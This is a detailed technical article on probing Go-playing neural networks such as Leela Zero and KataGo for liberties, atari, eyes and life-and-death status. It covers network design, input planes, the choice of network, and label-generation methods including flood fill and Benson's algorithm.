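# Probing Go-playing neural networks for liberties, atari, eyes and life-and-death status

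## Go rules, Go-playing networks and what a probe measures

Probing tests what information a neural network holds in its inner layers. A researcher feeds many inputs to a trained network, records the numbers its layers produce (the activations), and trains a small classifier, the probe, to recognise a concept from those numbers alone. For networks that play the board game Go, the concepts come from human players. They include a stone one move from capture (atari), a safe hole inside a formation (an eye), and whether a formation will live or die. Most Go networks learn only to choose moves and predict winners. Their training doesn't label eyes, so a probe that finds eyes in the activations has found something the network learned in training.

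Concepts on the same Go board also vary widely in difficulty. A few lines of code can count the free points next to a stone, but a strong player may need several minutes of reading ahead to decide whether a surrounded group of stones will survive.

### The rules on one small position

Black and White take turns placing stones on the empty points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, or 361 points. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. In the scoring that Go programs normally use, each player scores one for every grid point their stones occupy or surround, and the higher total wins.

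In the lower left corner of a board, with columns lettered from the left and rows numbered from the bottom, Black has five stones, on A2, B2, C2, D2 and D1. White has a wall around them on A3, B3, C3, D3, E3, E2 and E1. Inside Black's stones, A1, B1 and C1 are empty. Suppose for now that the wall connects to white stones that Black has no hope of capturing.

Black's five stones are connected along the lines of the board (diagonals do not count), so they form one chain. Computer-Go papers such as *A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (2022) call it a block, a word that means something else in network design. The chain's liberties are A1, B1 and C1, the empty points next to it. If White fills all three, the chain comes off the board. When only one liberty remains, the chain is in atari, and White threatens to capture it on the next move.

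A single liberty can decide a game. In one test position from *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), Black plays an atari that White has to answer, and the game stays roughly even. Shifting one black stone gives White's stones an extra liberty, so the same move threatens nothing and Black's estimated chance of winning drops to about 3%.

In the corner position, whether the black stones live depends on who plays B1 first. If Black does, the empty space splits into two separate points, A1 and C1, called eyes. A white stone on A1 would have no liberty and would capture nothing, because Black still has C1. The same holds at C1 while A1 is open. To capture the black stones, White would have to fill both points at once, which the rules do not allow, so the stones are permanently alive. If White gets to B1 first, Black can no longer make two eyes. White can follow with A1 and then C1, and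 if Black captures the white stones inside, White can play in the emptied space again and capture all the black stones a little later. Black's stones are then dead, even though they may stay on the board until the end of the game.

Before anyone plays B1, the stones are undecided, meaning neither alive nor dead. Players call these three conditions status, which always assumes best play by both sides. Status belongs to a group rather than a chain, because nearby chains that the opponent cannot separate live or die together. Liberty count does not determine status, since the undecided chain had three liberties and the living one has two.

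Ko complicates this. Further along the bottom edge, suppose White has stones on P1, Q2 and R1, Black has stones on O1 and P2, and Q1 is empty. Black plays Q1 and captures the stone on P1. Black's new stone now has only P1 as a liberty, so White could capture it straight back, and the two players could repeat this forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. White must first play elsewhere, preferably a threat that Black has to answer, and may then retake. When a group's second eye depends on such a ko, its survival depends on which player has more threats elsewhere on the board.

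Black's five stones can survive if White's wall is not safe. White has just played B1, so Black cannot make two eyes, but strong black stones outside have left the wall with two liberties, no eye and no way to gain more liberties. Black moves next and fills one of the wall's liberties, White plays A1, and Black fills the other liberty, capturing the wall one move before White could have captured the five stones by playing C1. If the wall has three liberties instead of two, White captures first. This is a capturing race, in which the same five stones on the same points can live or die depending on the wall's liberties on its far side.

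In a capturing race, players count the moves the opponent needs to capture a chain, which may exceed the chain's number of liberties. Strong players call this count fighting liberties. For example, a chain with two liberties takes three moves to capture if one liberty is an eye and the opponent must connect a stone before filling the other.

A race can also end in seki, where neither side captures and both sets of stones survive. In a longer version of the corner, Black's chain runs from A2 to G2 and down to G1, and White's surrounding wall is again safe. Inside, White has stones on B1, C1, D1 and E1, leaving A1 and F1 empty. If Black fills either empty point, White fills the other and captures the whole black chain. If White fills either, Black fills the other, captures five stones and gets a space large enough for two eyes. Both players therefore leave the position alone.

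### Inside an AlphaGo-type network

The networks that researchers probe descend from DeepMind's AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two networks, a policy network that selects moves and a value network that evaluates positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, merged the two networks into one and learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its design layer by layer, and most later Go networks use that design.

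The network receives a position as a stack of 19 by 19 grids of numbers. AlphaGo Zero uses 17 grids, which encode the recent positions of each side's stones and whose turn it is. Other networks use different grids.

The first layer is a convolution with 256 filters. Each filter is a 3 by 3 window of weights that slides across the board. At each point, it multiplies the numbers under the window by its weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same everywhere, so a shape produces the same response wherever it appears, apart from effects at the edge. Each filter turns the whole stack into one new 19 by 19 sheet, called a channel. The network then rescales the channels and sets negative numbers to zero.

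Next come the residual blocks, 19 of them in the smaller AlphaGo Zero and 39 in the larger. A block applies two more 3 by 3 convolutions and adds the result to what came in:

output = max(0, x + F(x))

Here x is the block's input and F stands for its two convolutions with the rescaling. The addition allows a pattern computed in an early block to reach much later blocks. A network in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) still consists of one convolution followed by 19 such blocks, though its output layers differ.

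Each 3 by 3 convolution lets information travel one point in every direction. After the first convolution and k blocks, the activations at a point can depend on stones up to 1 + 2k points away. Opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart, so an activation at one edge can't depend on a stone at the other until the ninth block. These distances are upper limits, and a network may need more depth to follow a long, winding chain.

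After the last block, the network splits into two short branches called heads. AlphaGo Zero's policy head outputs 362 scores, one for each point and one for passing, and these scores become probabilities. Its value head outputs one number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and +1 (the player to move will win).

The engine does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a tree search, and each step of the search walks down from the current position through possible replies. At every branching it follows the move c with the largest value of

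V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

where V(c) is the average evaluation found so far below that move, P(c) is the probability from the policy head, N is the number of times the search has already gone through any of the available moves, and n(c) is the number of times it has gone through this one. The constant 1.1 is the setting that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for the engine KataGo. On reaching a position outside the tree, the search runs the network once on it and passes the new evaluation back up the path.

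In an invented example, the search has gone through one move 89 times, with V = 0.55 and P = 0.6, and through another 11 times, with V = 0.54 and P = 0.1. The formula gives about 0.62 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so the search tries the second move next even though both heads score the first higher. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these steps per move in its self-play games, then chose its move according to how often the search had visited each one.

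Search makes a Go engine much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 when it directly played the move its policy head ranked highest. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Probes read only the network, so search may correct a misjudgement that a probe exposes.

Training ties the two together. The engine plays itself, and the network's weights change so as to reduce

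(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the value head's prediction. In the second, π is the share of search visits each move received and p is the policy head's output. The third term penalizes large weights θ. The formula doesn't include liberties, eyes or status, so if AlphaGo Zero's activations encode information about them, it is because that information helped to predict moves and winners.

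DeepMind never released these networks, so outside researchers work with open successors. ELF OpenGo, which Facebook researchers described in 2019, reimplements AlphaGo Zero and won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Leela Zero is a close copy of AlphaGo Zero that volunteers trained on donated computing time until the project stopped in 2021. KataGo, from Wu's 2019 paper, reached a higher level than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. It adds layers that pool each channel over the whole board and feed the result back to every point, so information can cross the board faster than through convolutions alone. KataGo also trains on extra targets. One is which player will own each point at the end of the game, which is close to a label for life and death.

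### What a probe measures

At a given layer, AlphaGo Zero's activations form 256 channels of 361 numbers each. Pick one point on the board and read off its value in every channel, and the result is a list of 256 numbers, a. A linear probe turns the list into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe has one weight in w for each channel, plus the constant b. To train it, a researcher runs the network on many positions, attaches a label to each list (for example, 1 if the stone at that point is in atari and 0 if not), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The network stays frozen. As an invented example with two channels, let w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a = (1.5, 0.5). Then w · a + b = 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of about 0.82. To predict a quantity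 such as the number of liberties, the probe omits the sigmoid and uses w · a + b as its prediction.

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activation channels. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers, so it can combine channels in more complicated ways. Research on Othello, a simpler board game, used both. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a two-layer nonlinear probe recovered the contents of individual squares, with errors as low as about 2%, from networks that had seen only game data. Early linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" failed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Nanda and colleagues then succeeded by training one linear probe per square to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move. The networks had encoded the board linearly,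 but relative to that player rather than by colour. AlphaGo Zero's input already separates the player's own stones from the opponent's, so "mine" and "yours" are natural labels for Go as well.

A nonlinear probe, if powerful enough, could work out the concept itself from activations that only record where the stones are. Linear probes carry less of this risk but still some, so researchers also train the same probe on the raw board for comparison. A linear probe's score is best taken as a measure of how accessible a concept is at a given layer. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) points out that this score does not separate overlapping concepts.

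Accuracy is a poor way to score probes because many concepts are rare. If 3% of chains were in atari (an invented figure), a probe that always answered "no" would be right 97% of the time. The usual alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, suppose three chains in atari score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two chains not in atari score 0.6 and 0.1 (also invented). The chain in atari scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

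Measured scores vary around these values. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026), researchers fitted probes to a language model's activations on board positions after shuffling the labels, using 999 shuffles for each comparison. The AUC averaged 0.50, as expected, but the highest was 0.61. A probe's score of 0.6 on a small sample may therefore be due to chance.

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, fitted linear probes to every layer of ELF OpenGo and of a second network trained on human games. One probe predicted whether a human commentator had used the word "atari" about a position. On ELF OpenGo it reached an AUC of 0.73, well above chance, so the activations correlate with commentators' use of the word. This doesn't show that ELF OpenGo uses the information to choose moves, and Tomlin and colleagues call the method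 "fundamentally a correlational" one. A layer can encode information that no later layer uses, especially in a residual network, where the additions carry earlier results forward. To test whether the network uses the information, an experimenter has to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

Probing a Go network can help show which concepts a probe can decode at each depth, and whether facts that follow directly from the stones, like atari, appear earlier than those that require reading ahead, like life-and-death status.

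Another question is whether the network computes a group's status locally, from the shapes around each stone, or globally, by passing information through the whole group. The capturing race in the corner shows why local shapes may not be enough, but convolutions pass information across the board slowly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes living stones spread over the whole board as extremely hard for convolutional networks to recognise.

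The remaining question is whether probe results predict mistakes, which can be tested on a known failure of KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that lures KataGo into losing a cyclic group, a large ring of stones around other stones. The opponent plays worse than most amateurs, yet it won 72% of its games against KataGo searching ten million positions per move. If a probe starts to misread such a ring before KataGo plays a wrong move, probing could warn of a blunder that search fails to prevent.

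## Choosing a network: which Go facts are given as input and which are learned

A probe for atari would probably score close to perfectly on KataGo's first layers, but this would show very little about what the network has learned, because KataGo's input includes a grid that marks every stone with exactly one liberty. The same probe would be informative on Leela Zero, because its input contains only stones, recent history and whose turn it is. Researchers therefore need to check which facts a network is given as input before training a probe on it.

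### What each network receives

Go papers call each input grid a plane, and most planes hold only zeros and ones. AlphaGo's 2016 paper lists 48 planes, many of which encode facts that a program computes from the rules. Clark and Storkey's *Training Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2015) describes an earlier network with seven. Some later networks still take facts computed from the rules as input, including the 24-plane network in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019).

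A ladder, listed in the table, is a chase in which one player gives atari on every move and the other cannot escape.

| Network | Planes | Go facts supplied beyond stones, history and turn |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey (2015) | 7 | Each side's stones, split into those with one, two, and three or more liberties; the point where ko forbids a move |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 48 | Liberties of each stone; liberties after a move; how many stones a move captures; how many of the player's own stones it puts in atari; ladder captures and escapes; legal moves that do not fill the player's own eyes |
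| *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* | 24 | Liberties of each stone (8 planes); liberties after a move (4 planes) |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), the design that ELF OpenGo reimplements | 17 | None |
| Leela Zero | 18 | None (two planes for whose turn it is, where AlphaGo Zero has one) |
| KataGo, as in Wu | 18, plus 10 numbers for the whole board | Stones with one, two or three liberties; points where ko forbids a move; stones that a ladder can capture, now and in the last two positions; moves that start a working ladder; pass-alive areas |

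With eight liberty planes, a linear probe can recover the count from the input alone. If x₁ is 1 for a stone with one liberty, x₂ for a stone with two, and so on, the count is

x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … + 8x₈

which is exact up to seven liberties, because the last plane covers every stone with eight or more. KataGo's planes stop at three. A stone with a 0 in all three has at least four liberties, and the input doesn't give the exact number. Atari is therefore a poor target for a probe on KataGo, while telling a chain with five liberties from one with nine is still a fair test.

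The pass-alive planes already contain part of the life-and-death status. They come from a version of an algorithm by David Benson that finds areas a player keeps even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. Black's corner chain with eyes at A1 and C1 qualifies. Suppose instead that Black's chain runs from A2 to E2 and down to E1, around four empty points. It is also alive, because Black can answer White's B1 with C1, or C1 with B1, and make two eyes. But White could capture it with four moves in a row, so it isn't pass-alive and KataGo's input doesn't mark it. A status probe on KataGo should be scored on groups like this one, excluding those whose status is already in the input.

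A program even has to read ahead to fill in the ladder planes. A researcher testing whether a network looks ahead internally would therefore have to leave ladders out of a study of KataGo or choose another network.

Supplying these facts speeds up learning, but networks can learn to play without them. Wu trained a version of KataGo with no game-specific planes and without two small optimizations for the end of the game. After about two days' worth of self-play, it had an Elo rating of 1168, against 1329 for the full version, and it needed roughly 1.55 times as much training to reach the same level. The best comparison for a probing study would be two networks that differ only in whether they receive these planes, because any difference in the probe's score would then come from the planes. Wu released the models from his main run, so a researcher would probably have to train the pair. This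 is feasible on a small scale, since KataGo's code is open and, according to Wu, people have reached strong amateur level from scratch on single GPUs within days.

Imitation may take even less compute. The vibego project trained a small network to copy a much larger KataGo network, giving it only 14 of the planes in KataGo's later input format. The same method could train a copy with no liberty planes, though the KataGo network it learned from would still have them.

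Training targets can also give facts away. For KataGo's ownership target, the quantity that training reduces is

−w Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

where the sum runs over every point l and both players p. The label o is 1 if the player ends up owning the point, 0 if not and 0.5 if the players share it, and ô is the network's prediction. The weight w is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board, so the average ownership error counts as much as the error in predicting the winner, which also has a weight of 1.5. A probe that finds status in KataGo has found something close to what training asked for. In Leela Zero, only moves and game results could have produced it.

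### Wu's remark on liberty counts

Without liberty planes, a network has to work out a chain's liberties by passing information along the chain. In an online discussion while the Leela Zero project was still running, Wu said that networks easily count the liberties of small groups, but that large, sprawling groups were difficult for the best architectures known at the time. He added that a bot given the counts may still misjudge clever tactical moves or the status of groups, but that, as far as he could tell, its blind spots for liberty shortages disappeared entirely. KataGo's later failures on cyclic groups limit this claim.

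This is a developer's informal observation, given without figures, but it can be tested. If Wu is right, a probe for liberty counts on Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo should make larger errors on large chains than on small ones, and a single average over all chains would hide that difference. The liberty planes in KataGo's paper only go up to three liberties, so they don't give the exact count in a race between two big groups with eight liberties each.

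Wu said that liberty counts did not help much with ladders, even though the chains in a ladder are usually small. A stone far away along the diagonal, across empty space, can decide the result. Search can solve a ladder given enough visits, but it has to solve it again in every variation. When Wu added input planes marking which stones a ladder could capture, the bot stopped misjudging common ladders. It also became weaker in rare positions where chasing stones along a failing ladder works because of its effect on the other side of the board.

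### Global pooling

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives ko, where the right move in one corner can depend on threats in another, as an example of why KataGo benefits from its pooling layers. In the networks of his 2019 paper, two or three of the residual blocks contain such a layer between their two convolutions. It works as follows:

1. The first convolution produces its channels, and the layer uses a few of them as pooled channels, with negative values set to zero.
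2. For each pooled channel, the layer computes three numbers over the whole board: the mean, the mean times a factor that depends on the board's width, and the maximum.
3. A set of learned weights turns all these numbers into one number for each of the remaining channels.
4. The layer adds that number to its channel at every point of the board, and the second convolution continues from there.

For example, suppose one pooled channel is 1 at six points where Black has a ko threat and 0 at the other 355. Its mean is 6/361, about 0.017. If the weights are 30 for the mean and 0 for the other two numbers, the layer adds about 0.5 to another channel at all 361 points, including those around the ko.

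Wu found that training runs reached an Elo rating of 1329 with pooling and 1153 without it, and that pooling made more difference later in training than at the start.

KataGo's first convolution is 5 by 5, so before the first pooling block, an activation after k blocks can depend only on stones within 2 + 2k points. The pooling block removes this limit by giving every point a summary of the entire board. If a probe on a later block finds information about distant stones, the researcher can't conclude that it travelled along the chain, because it may have come through the summary. Recording activations just before and just after a pooling block helps to separate the two routes.

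The summary can also inflate a probe's score. If the pooled numbers carry an estimate of who is winning, a status probe could beat chance using that estimate alone, because the losing side has more dead groups. Comparing living and dead groups of the same colour in the same position removes most of this effect, since the layer adds the same number at every point on the board.

However, pooling does not work well for counting one chain's liberties. If a channel marks the liberties of several chains, its mean combines them. The network would first have to single out one chain, which requires following it across the board.

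Pooled channels may still be a good place to look for life-and-death status. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu described visualizing the activations that fed a pooling layer in a smaller, earlier network. They looked to him like predicted territory, which depends on which groups live.

### KataGo's networks in late 2026

The largest network in Wu's paper had 20 blocks and 256 channels. Later networks are named for their size, so b18c384nbt has 18 blocks and 384 channels. The "nbt" stands for nested bottleneck, a design KataGo introduced with version 1.12 in January 2023. A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels, applies 3 by 3 convolutions to the smaller set, and then expands it again. According to the documentation of miniosl, a University of Tokyo code library that adopts KataGo's design, the block has four such convolutions inside the bottleneck, where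 the usual block has two. Information can therefore travel up to four points per block, so block 5 in one of these networks is not comparable with block 5 in Leela Zero. Plotting a probe's score against the number of convolutions gives a fairer comparison.

The public training run, in which volunteers generate the games, moved to a 28-block network of this type in May 2024. In April 2026, outside contributors working with the company ZhiziGo contributed a 40-block one with 768 channels.

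KataGo then switched to transformers. Its release notes of 25 May, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental code for training them, and version 1.17.0, on 29 July, was the first official release that could play with them. KataGo described the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models and uploaded the first ones to the public run by 25 August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer, kata1-tf3-b11c768, which has 11 blocks and 768 channels, judging by its name. The developers wrote in September that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back, so the design may change again soon.

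A transformer's attention layers let each location take in information from any other location in one step, with weights the network computes from the board position. Attention can therefore give each stone different information, such as information from the far end of its own chain, whereas global pooling adds the same summary everywhere. In principle, attention is much better suited than global pooling to counting liberties.

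There is some evidence that attention helps with long-distance patterns. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, a network that alternates residual and transformer blocks. It recognised ladders with 80% accuracy, against 59% without the transformer blocks. However, a different transformer network, in *Adversarial policies in Go*, remained vulnerable to attacks with cyclic groups. Neither network is KataGo's, so these results may not carry over to the new models, and probe results from convolutional networks may not either.

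### Weights, checkpoints and a guide to choosing

The practical choice is between ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo. Wu ran matches against the first two using their published code and weights, and he notes that their networks are inter-compatible, so one program can run both. He also used Leela Zero networks from many stages of training. Because Leela Zero trained partly on games from ELF's networks, finding the same concept in both is weaker confirmation than finding it in two unrelated networks.

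KataGo's training is the best documented. The project has released the full history of networks and training games from its three major runs of 2019 and 2020, and the public run that followed has added 958 networks. Checkpoints from different stages can show when a concept becomes readable to a probe, but in most runs the networks also grew during training. In the 2020 run, the 6-block network came 0.75 days into the run and the 15-block network 7.5 days in, so a better probe score on the second could come from its size or from its extra training.

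The 20-block networks from that run avoid this problem because they all have the same number of blocks and channels, while their ratings rise from 959 after 15.5 days to 1645 at the end. The 10-block networks allow the same comparison over a smaller range, from −280 to 300 after extended training.

Seki is another reason to prefer the 2020 run to the 2019 one. The 2019 networks used batch normalization, which rescales each channel using averages over many positions. KataGo's developers dropped it for the 2020 run and say that some misjudgements of rare seki positions improved in runs without it, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

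KataGo's networks also play on several board sizes, with smaller boards placed inside a larger grid. Convolutions write nonzero values into the unused space, and a later step resets them to zero. Activations saved between those steps include points that are not on the board, and a researcher should discard these points before training the probe.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists several specialised models, some with the original PyTorch files, which make it easier to record activations than the engine's own format. One is a 6-block network that is too shallow to cover the whole board at once and is particularly weak in capturing races and with very large groups. Another, from October 2024, is for a variant in which Black starts with 17 to 20 stones or the whole edge, and White tries to make a living group anywhere. This network is an unusual but promising subject for status probes because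 its value output is nearly a life-and-death judgement.

| Question | Network to choose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a network learn atari and liberty counts on its own? | Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo | The input has no liberty planes |
| Does a network learn status from moves and results alone? | Leela Zero | No ownership target in training |
| Do liberty planes change what the network learns? | Two small KataGo networks, trained with and without the planes | Everything else stays the same |
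| When in training does a concept appear? | KataGo's 20-block networks from 2020 | Many checkpoints of one size |
| Does limited depth hurt judgement of large groups? | KataGo's 6-block network beside a deeper one | The shallow network cannot cover the board |
| Does attention change how status spreads along a group? | KataGo's 2026 transformers beside its 28-block network | Both come from the same public run |
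| Do probes predict the mistakes of a strong engine? | A recent KataGo network | Its mistakes are the ones that matter to users |

For a first study of liberties and atari, Leela Zero is the safest choice, because its input doesn't give either one directly and its plain residual blocks make results at different depths easy to interpret. Eyes can be studied in either Leela Zero or KataGo, since KataGo's input marks only the eyes of groups that are already pass-alive. For life-and-death status, it is better to probe both networks if possible, because a concept that a probe can read from KataGo but not from Leela Zero may have been learned from KataGo's ownership target.

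## Writing the labels for liberties, atari, eyes and status

The labels for a probe have to come from outside the network, and mistakes in them lower the probe's score just as a weakness in the network would. A short program can label liberties and atari without error. Eyes are harder to label because the simplest definition fails in several common shapes. No program can label the status of every group, so a researcher has to combine several imperfect sources.

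### Liberties and atari

To count a chain's liberties, a program first has to find the whole chain, starting from any one of its stones. The usual method is a flood fill, which *Useful Algorithms*, a programmer's personal wiki, gives in a few lines of pseudocode. *Useful Algorithms* works with sets of points:

1. Start a set R that contains only the stone's own point.
2. Add every point next to R along the lines of the board.
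3. Remove from R every point that does not hold a stone of the same colour.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until R stops growing. R is now the chain.
5. Collect all the points next to R and remove those with enemy stones. The points that remain are the liberties.

For example, suppose Black has stones on D4, E4 and E5, with nothing else nearby. Starting from D4, the first round adds E4, the second adds E5, and the third adds nothing. The empty points next to the chain are C4, D3, D5, E3, F4, F5 and E6, so it has 7 liberties. Adding up the empty points next to each stone gives 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 instead, because D5 is next to both D4 and E5 and is counted twice.

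A chain's liberties are the distinct empty points next to it, so adding up its stones' separate counts can overstate the total. This matters for a neural network because convolutions compute sums, and a network that passed partial counts along the chain and added them would count shared liberties more than once. Straight chains don't reveal the error because no two of their stones share a liberty, so the test positions should include plenty of bent ones. It also helps to compute the sum of the stones' separate counts as a second label. If the probe's predictions on bent chains are closer to this sum than to the true count, the network is probably adding partial counts.

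Researchers who reuse someone else's code should check how it defines a group. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) uses "chain" for solidly connected stones and "group" for looser formations. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) and *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* use "group" for solidly connected stones. Landman's *Eyespace Values in Go* (1996) lists "unit", "string" and "army" as other names for solidly connected stones.

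A chain is in atari when it has one liberty, so a program can label this state directly from the liberty count. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* instead defines an atari as a move that leaves an enemy chain with a single liberty, which puts the label on an empty point rather than on a chain. For example, a chain with two liberties is not in atari, but the opponent can usually play an atari on either liberty. To label moves, a program has to place a stone on each empty point in turn, remove any captured stones and recount the liberties of the adjacent enemy chains.

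Tomlin and colleagues used a third kind of label, whether a human comment contains the word "atari". They warn that comments often mention things that did not happen in the game and leave out ataris that both players had already seen, so a low score on that label may reflect the commentators' habits.

Another label, for ladders, was built from liberty counts. It marks a point that is the last liberty of a friendly chain if playing there would give the chain exactly two liberties, leaving out trivial cases at the edge. This identifies moves that start or continue a ladder, but doesn't show whether the ladder works.

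### Eyes and the cases a simple rule gets wrong

Tomlin and colleagues labelled as an eye any connected area of empty points that stones of one colour completely surround, with no enemy stones inside. This rule requires no reading ahead. A program that only checks the colour of the bordering stones would also count the rest of the board as an eye after Black's first move, so the rule needs a size limit in practice.

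The rule misses eyes that contain dead stones, as Tomlin and colleagues acknowledge. In the four-point corner from the previous section, Black's chain runs from A2 to E2 and down to E1. If White plays B1 and Black answers at C1, D1 becomes an eye. A1 and B1 together form a second eye, because the white stone on B1 can't escape, and a second white stone on A1 would leave both without liberties. Black is alive with two eyes, but the rule finds only one.

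The opposite error comes from false eyes. Suppose Black has stones on A2, B2, B1, C2 and D1, and White has safe stones on A3, B3, C3, D2 and E1. The empty points A1 and C1 both satisfy the rule. But the D1 stone is not connected to Black's other stones and its only liberty is C1, so White can capture it by playing there. The ko rule stops Black from retaking at once, and White's next move, at A1, captures the other four stones. If Black fills C1 first to save the D1 stone, only one eye is left, and White captures all six stones by playing A1. Ko threats can delay this but not prevent it, so the group is dead even though it has two eyes under the rule.

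Players usually detect false eyes by looking at the diagonal points. Landman gives the traditional test, in which the owner of an eye must control the points directly next to it, plus one diagonal point if the eye is in a corner, two if it is on an edge and three if it is in the middle of the board. C1 is on an edge, so Black needs both of its diagonal points, B2 and D2. Black holds only B2, which makes the eye false.

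The diagonal test is easy to program but sometimes wrong. If a group forms a loop that includes the eye, the stones around the eye may connect through the rest of the loop. Landman shows a living group whose two eyes both fail the test. Such groups are extremely rare, though he cites one from a professional game in 1988. They still matter for probing because the groups KataGo misjudges are also loops.

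Landman's definition of topological life avoids the problem. A group is topologically alive if its chains completely surround at least two single-point eyes and every chain touches at least two of those eyes. In the corner above, the chain at D1 touches only the eye at C1, so the group is not topologically alive. A program can check this with the flood fill alone.

Large eyes cause a third error. The rule gives the same label to the three-point corner from the first section, which is undecided, and to the four-point corner, which is alive. Any rule that counts regions instead of possible eyes will have this problem.

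### Benson's algorithm

David Benson's 1976 algorithm, the source of KataGo's pass-alive planes, finds pass-alive chains by looking at regions. A black region is a connected area of points without black stones, whether the points are empty or white. A region is vital to a black chain if every empty point in it is a liberty of that chain. The algorithm has four steps:

1. List all the black chains and all the black regions.
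2. Delete every chain that has fewer than two vital regions.
3. Delete every region that borders on a deleted chain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining chains are pass-alive.

In the false-eye corner, Black has two chains, a large one (A2, B2, B1 and C2) and the single stone on D1. If Black has no other stones, there are three regions: A1, C1 and the rest of the board. The rest of the board is vital to neither chain, because most of its empty points aren't liberties of either chain.

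- **First round.** A1 and C1 are both vital to the large chain, but D1 has only C1. The algorithm deletes D1, and then it deletes C1 and the rest of the board because D1 borders on both.
- **Second round.** Only A1 remains for the large chain, so the algorithm deletes that chain too. No pass-alive chains are left.

If Black had a stone on D2 and White's wall were one point further out, all the black stones would form one chain with two vital regions, and the algorithm would keep it. The chain is safe because White has to fill all its liberties to capture it. White can fill every point but the last in a vital region, because filling the last would leave White's own stones without liberties while the chain still had a liberty in its other region.

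When Benson's test marks a chain as alive, the label is reliable, but the test finds few living chains. Niu and Müller, in *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go*, ran it on the final positions of 31 amateur games and 27 games by a Chinese professional. It proved only 16.9% of the points safe in the amateur games and 13.6% in the professional's. Raiko (2005), in *Benson's algorithm*, notes that a game may end before the test can prove any stones safe. Most chains that fail the test are alive or undecided, so a researcher can use it to label living groups but not dead ones.

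Labels for territory need a further condition. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) studies rules that forbid repeating any earlier whole-board position. Under these rules the chains are still safe, but their owner may not be allowed to make the captures needed to clear enemy stones out of the territory. Enemy stones can also occupy a point that touches none of the owner's stones, and once they are captured, the opponent can play there again. Kharma and Schintke therefore require every point of the region, including occupied ones, to touch the chain. This is one of several conditions in their proof, and a probe for the safety of stones doesn't need it.

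### Eyespace values and eye libraries

Landman's eyespace values distinguish several degrees between alive and dead. He treats the area where a group might make eyes as a small game in which the score is the number of eyes the group ends up with, up to two. He writes {1 | 0} for an area that gives Black one eye if Black moves first and none if White does. He gives this area a value of one half because two such areas together always produce exactly one eye. If White destroys the eye in one, Black completes the eye in the other.

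| Value | If Black moves first | If White moves first | Status if the group has no other eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 eyes | 0 eyes | Dead |
| ½ | 1 eye | 0 eyes | Dead |
| ¾ | An area worth 1½ | 0 eyes | Dead |
| 1 | 1 eye | 1 eye | Dead |
| 1∗ | 2 eyes | 0 eyes | Undecided |
| 1¼ | 2 eyes | An area worth ½ | Undecided |
| 1½ | 2 eyes | 1 eye | Undecided |
| 2 | 2 eyes | 2 eyes | Alive |

The three-point corner counts as 1½ eyes. If the same group has half an eye elsewhere, the total is 2 and the group is alive, because Black can answer a white move in one area by playing in the other. Landman points out that "unsettled" therefore describes a whole group, not a single area.

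For probing, eye values are better labelled as categories than as numbers. The values 1 and 1∗ both average one eye, but a group with value 1 is dead, while a group with value 1∗ can still live. A linear regression on the average number of eyes would train the probe to treat them as the same.

The theory assumes that the surrounding enemy groups are alive, that the group has enough outside liberties and that its eye areas don't affect each other. Landman found that 61 of 585 published life-and-death problems, about 10%, seemed to have two independent eye areas. Adding values is therefore useful in a minority of cases, and in most of the others a researcher needs the right value for a single area.

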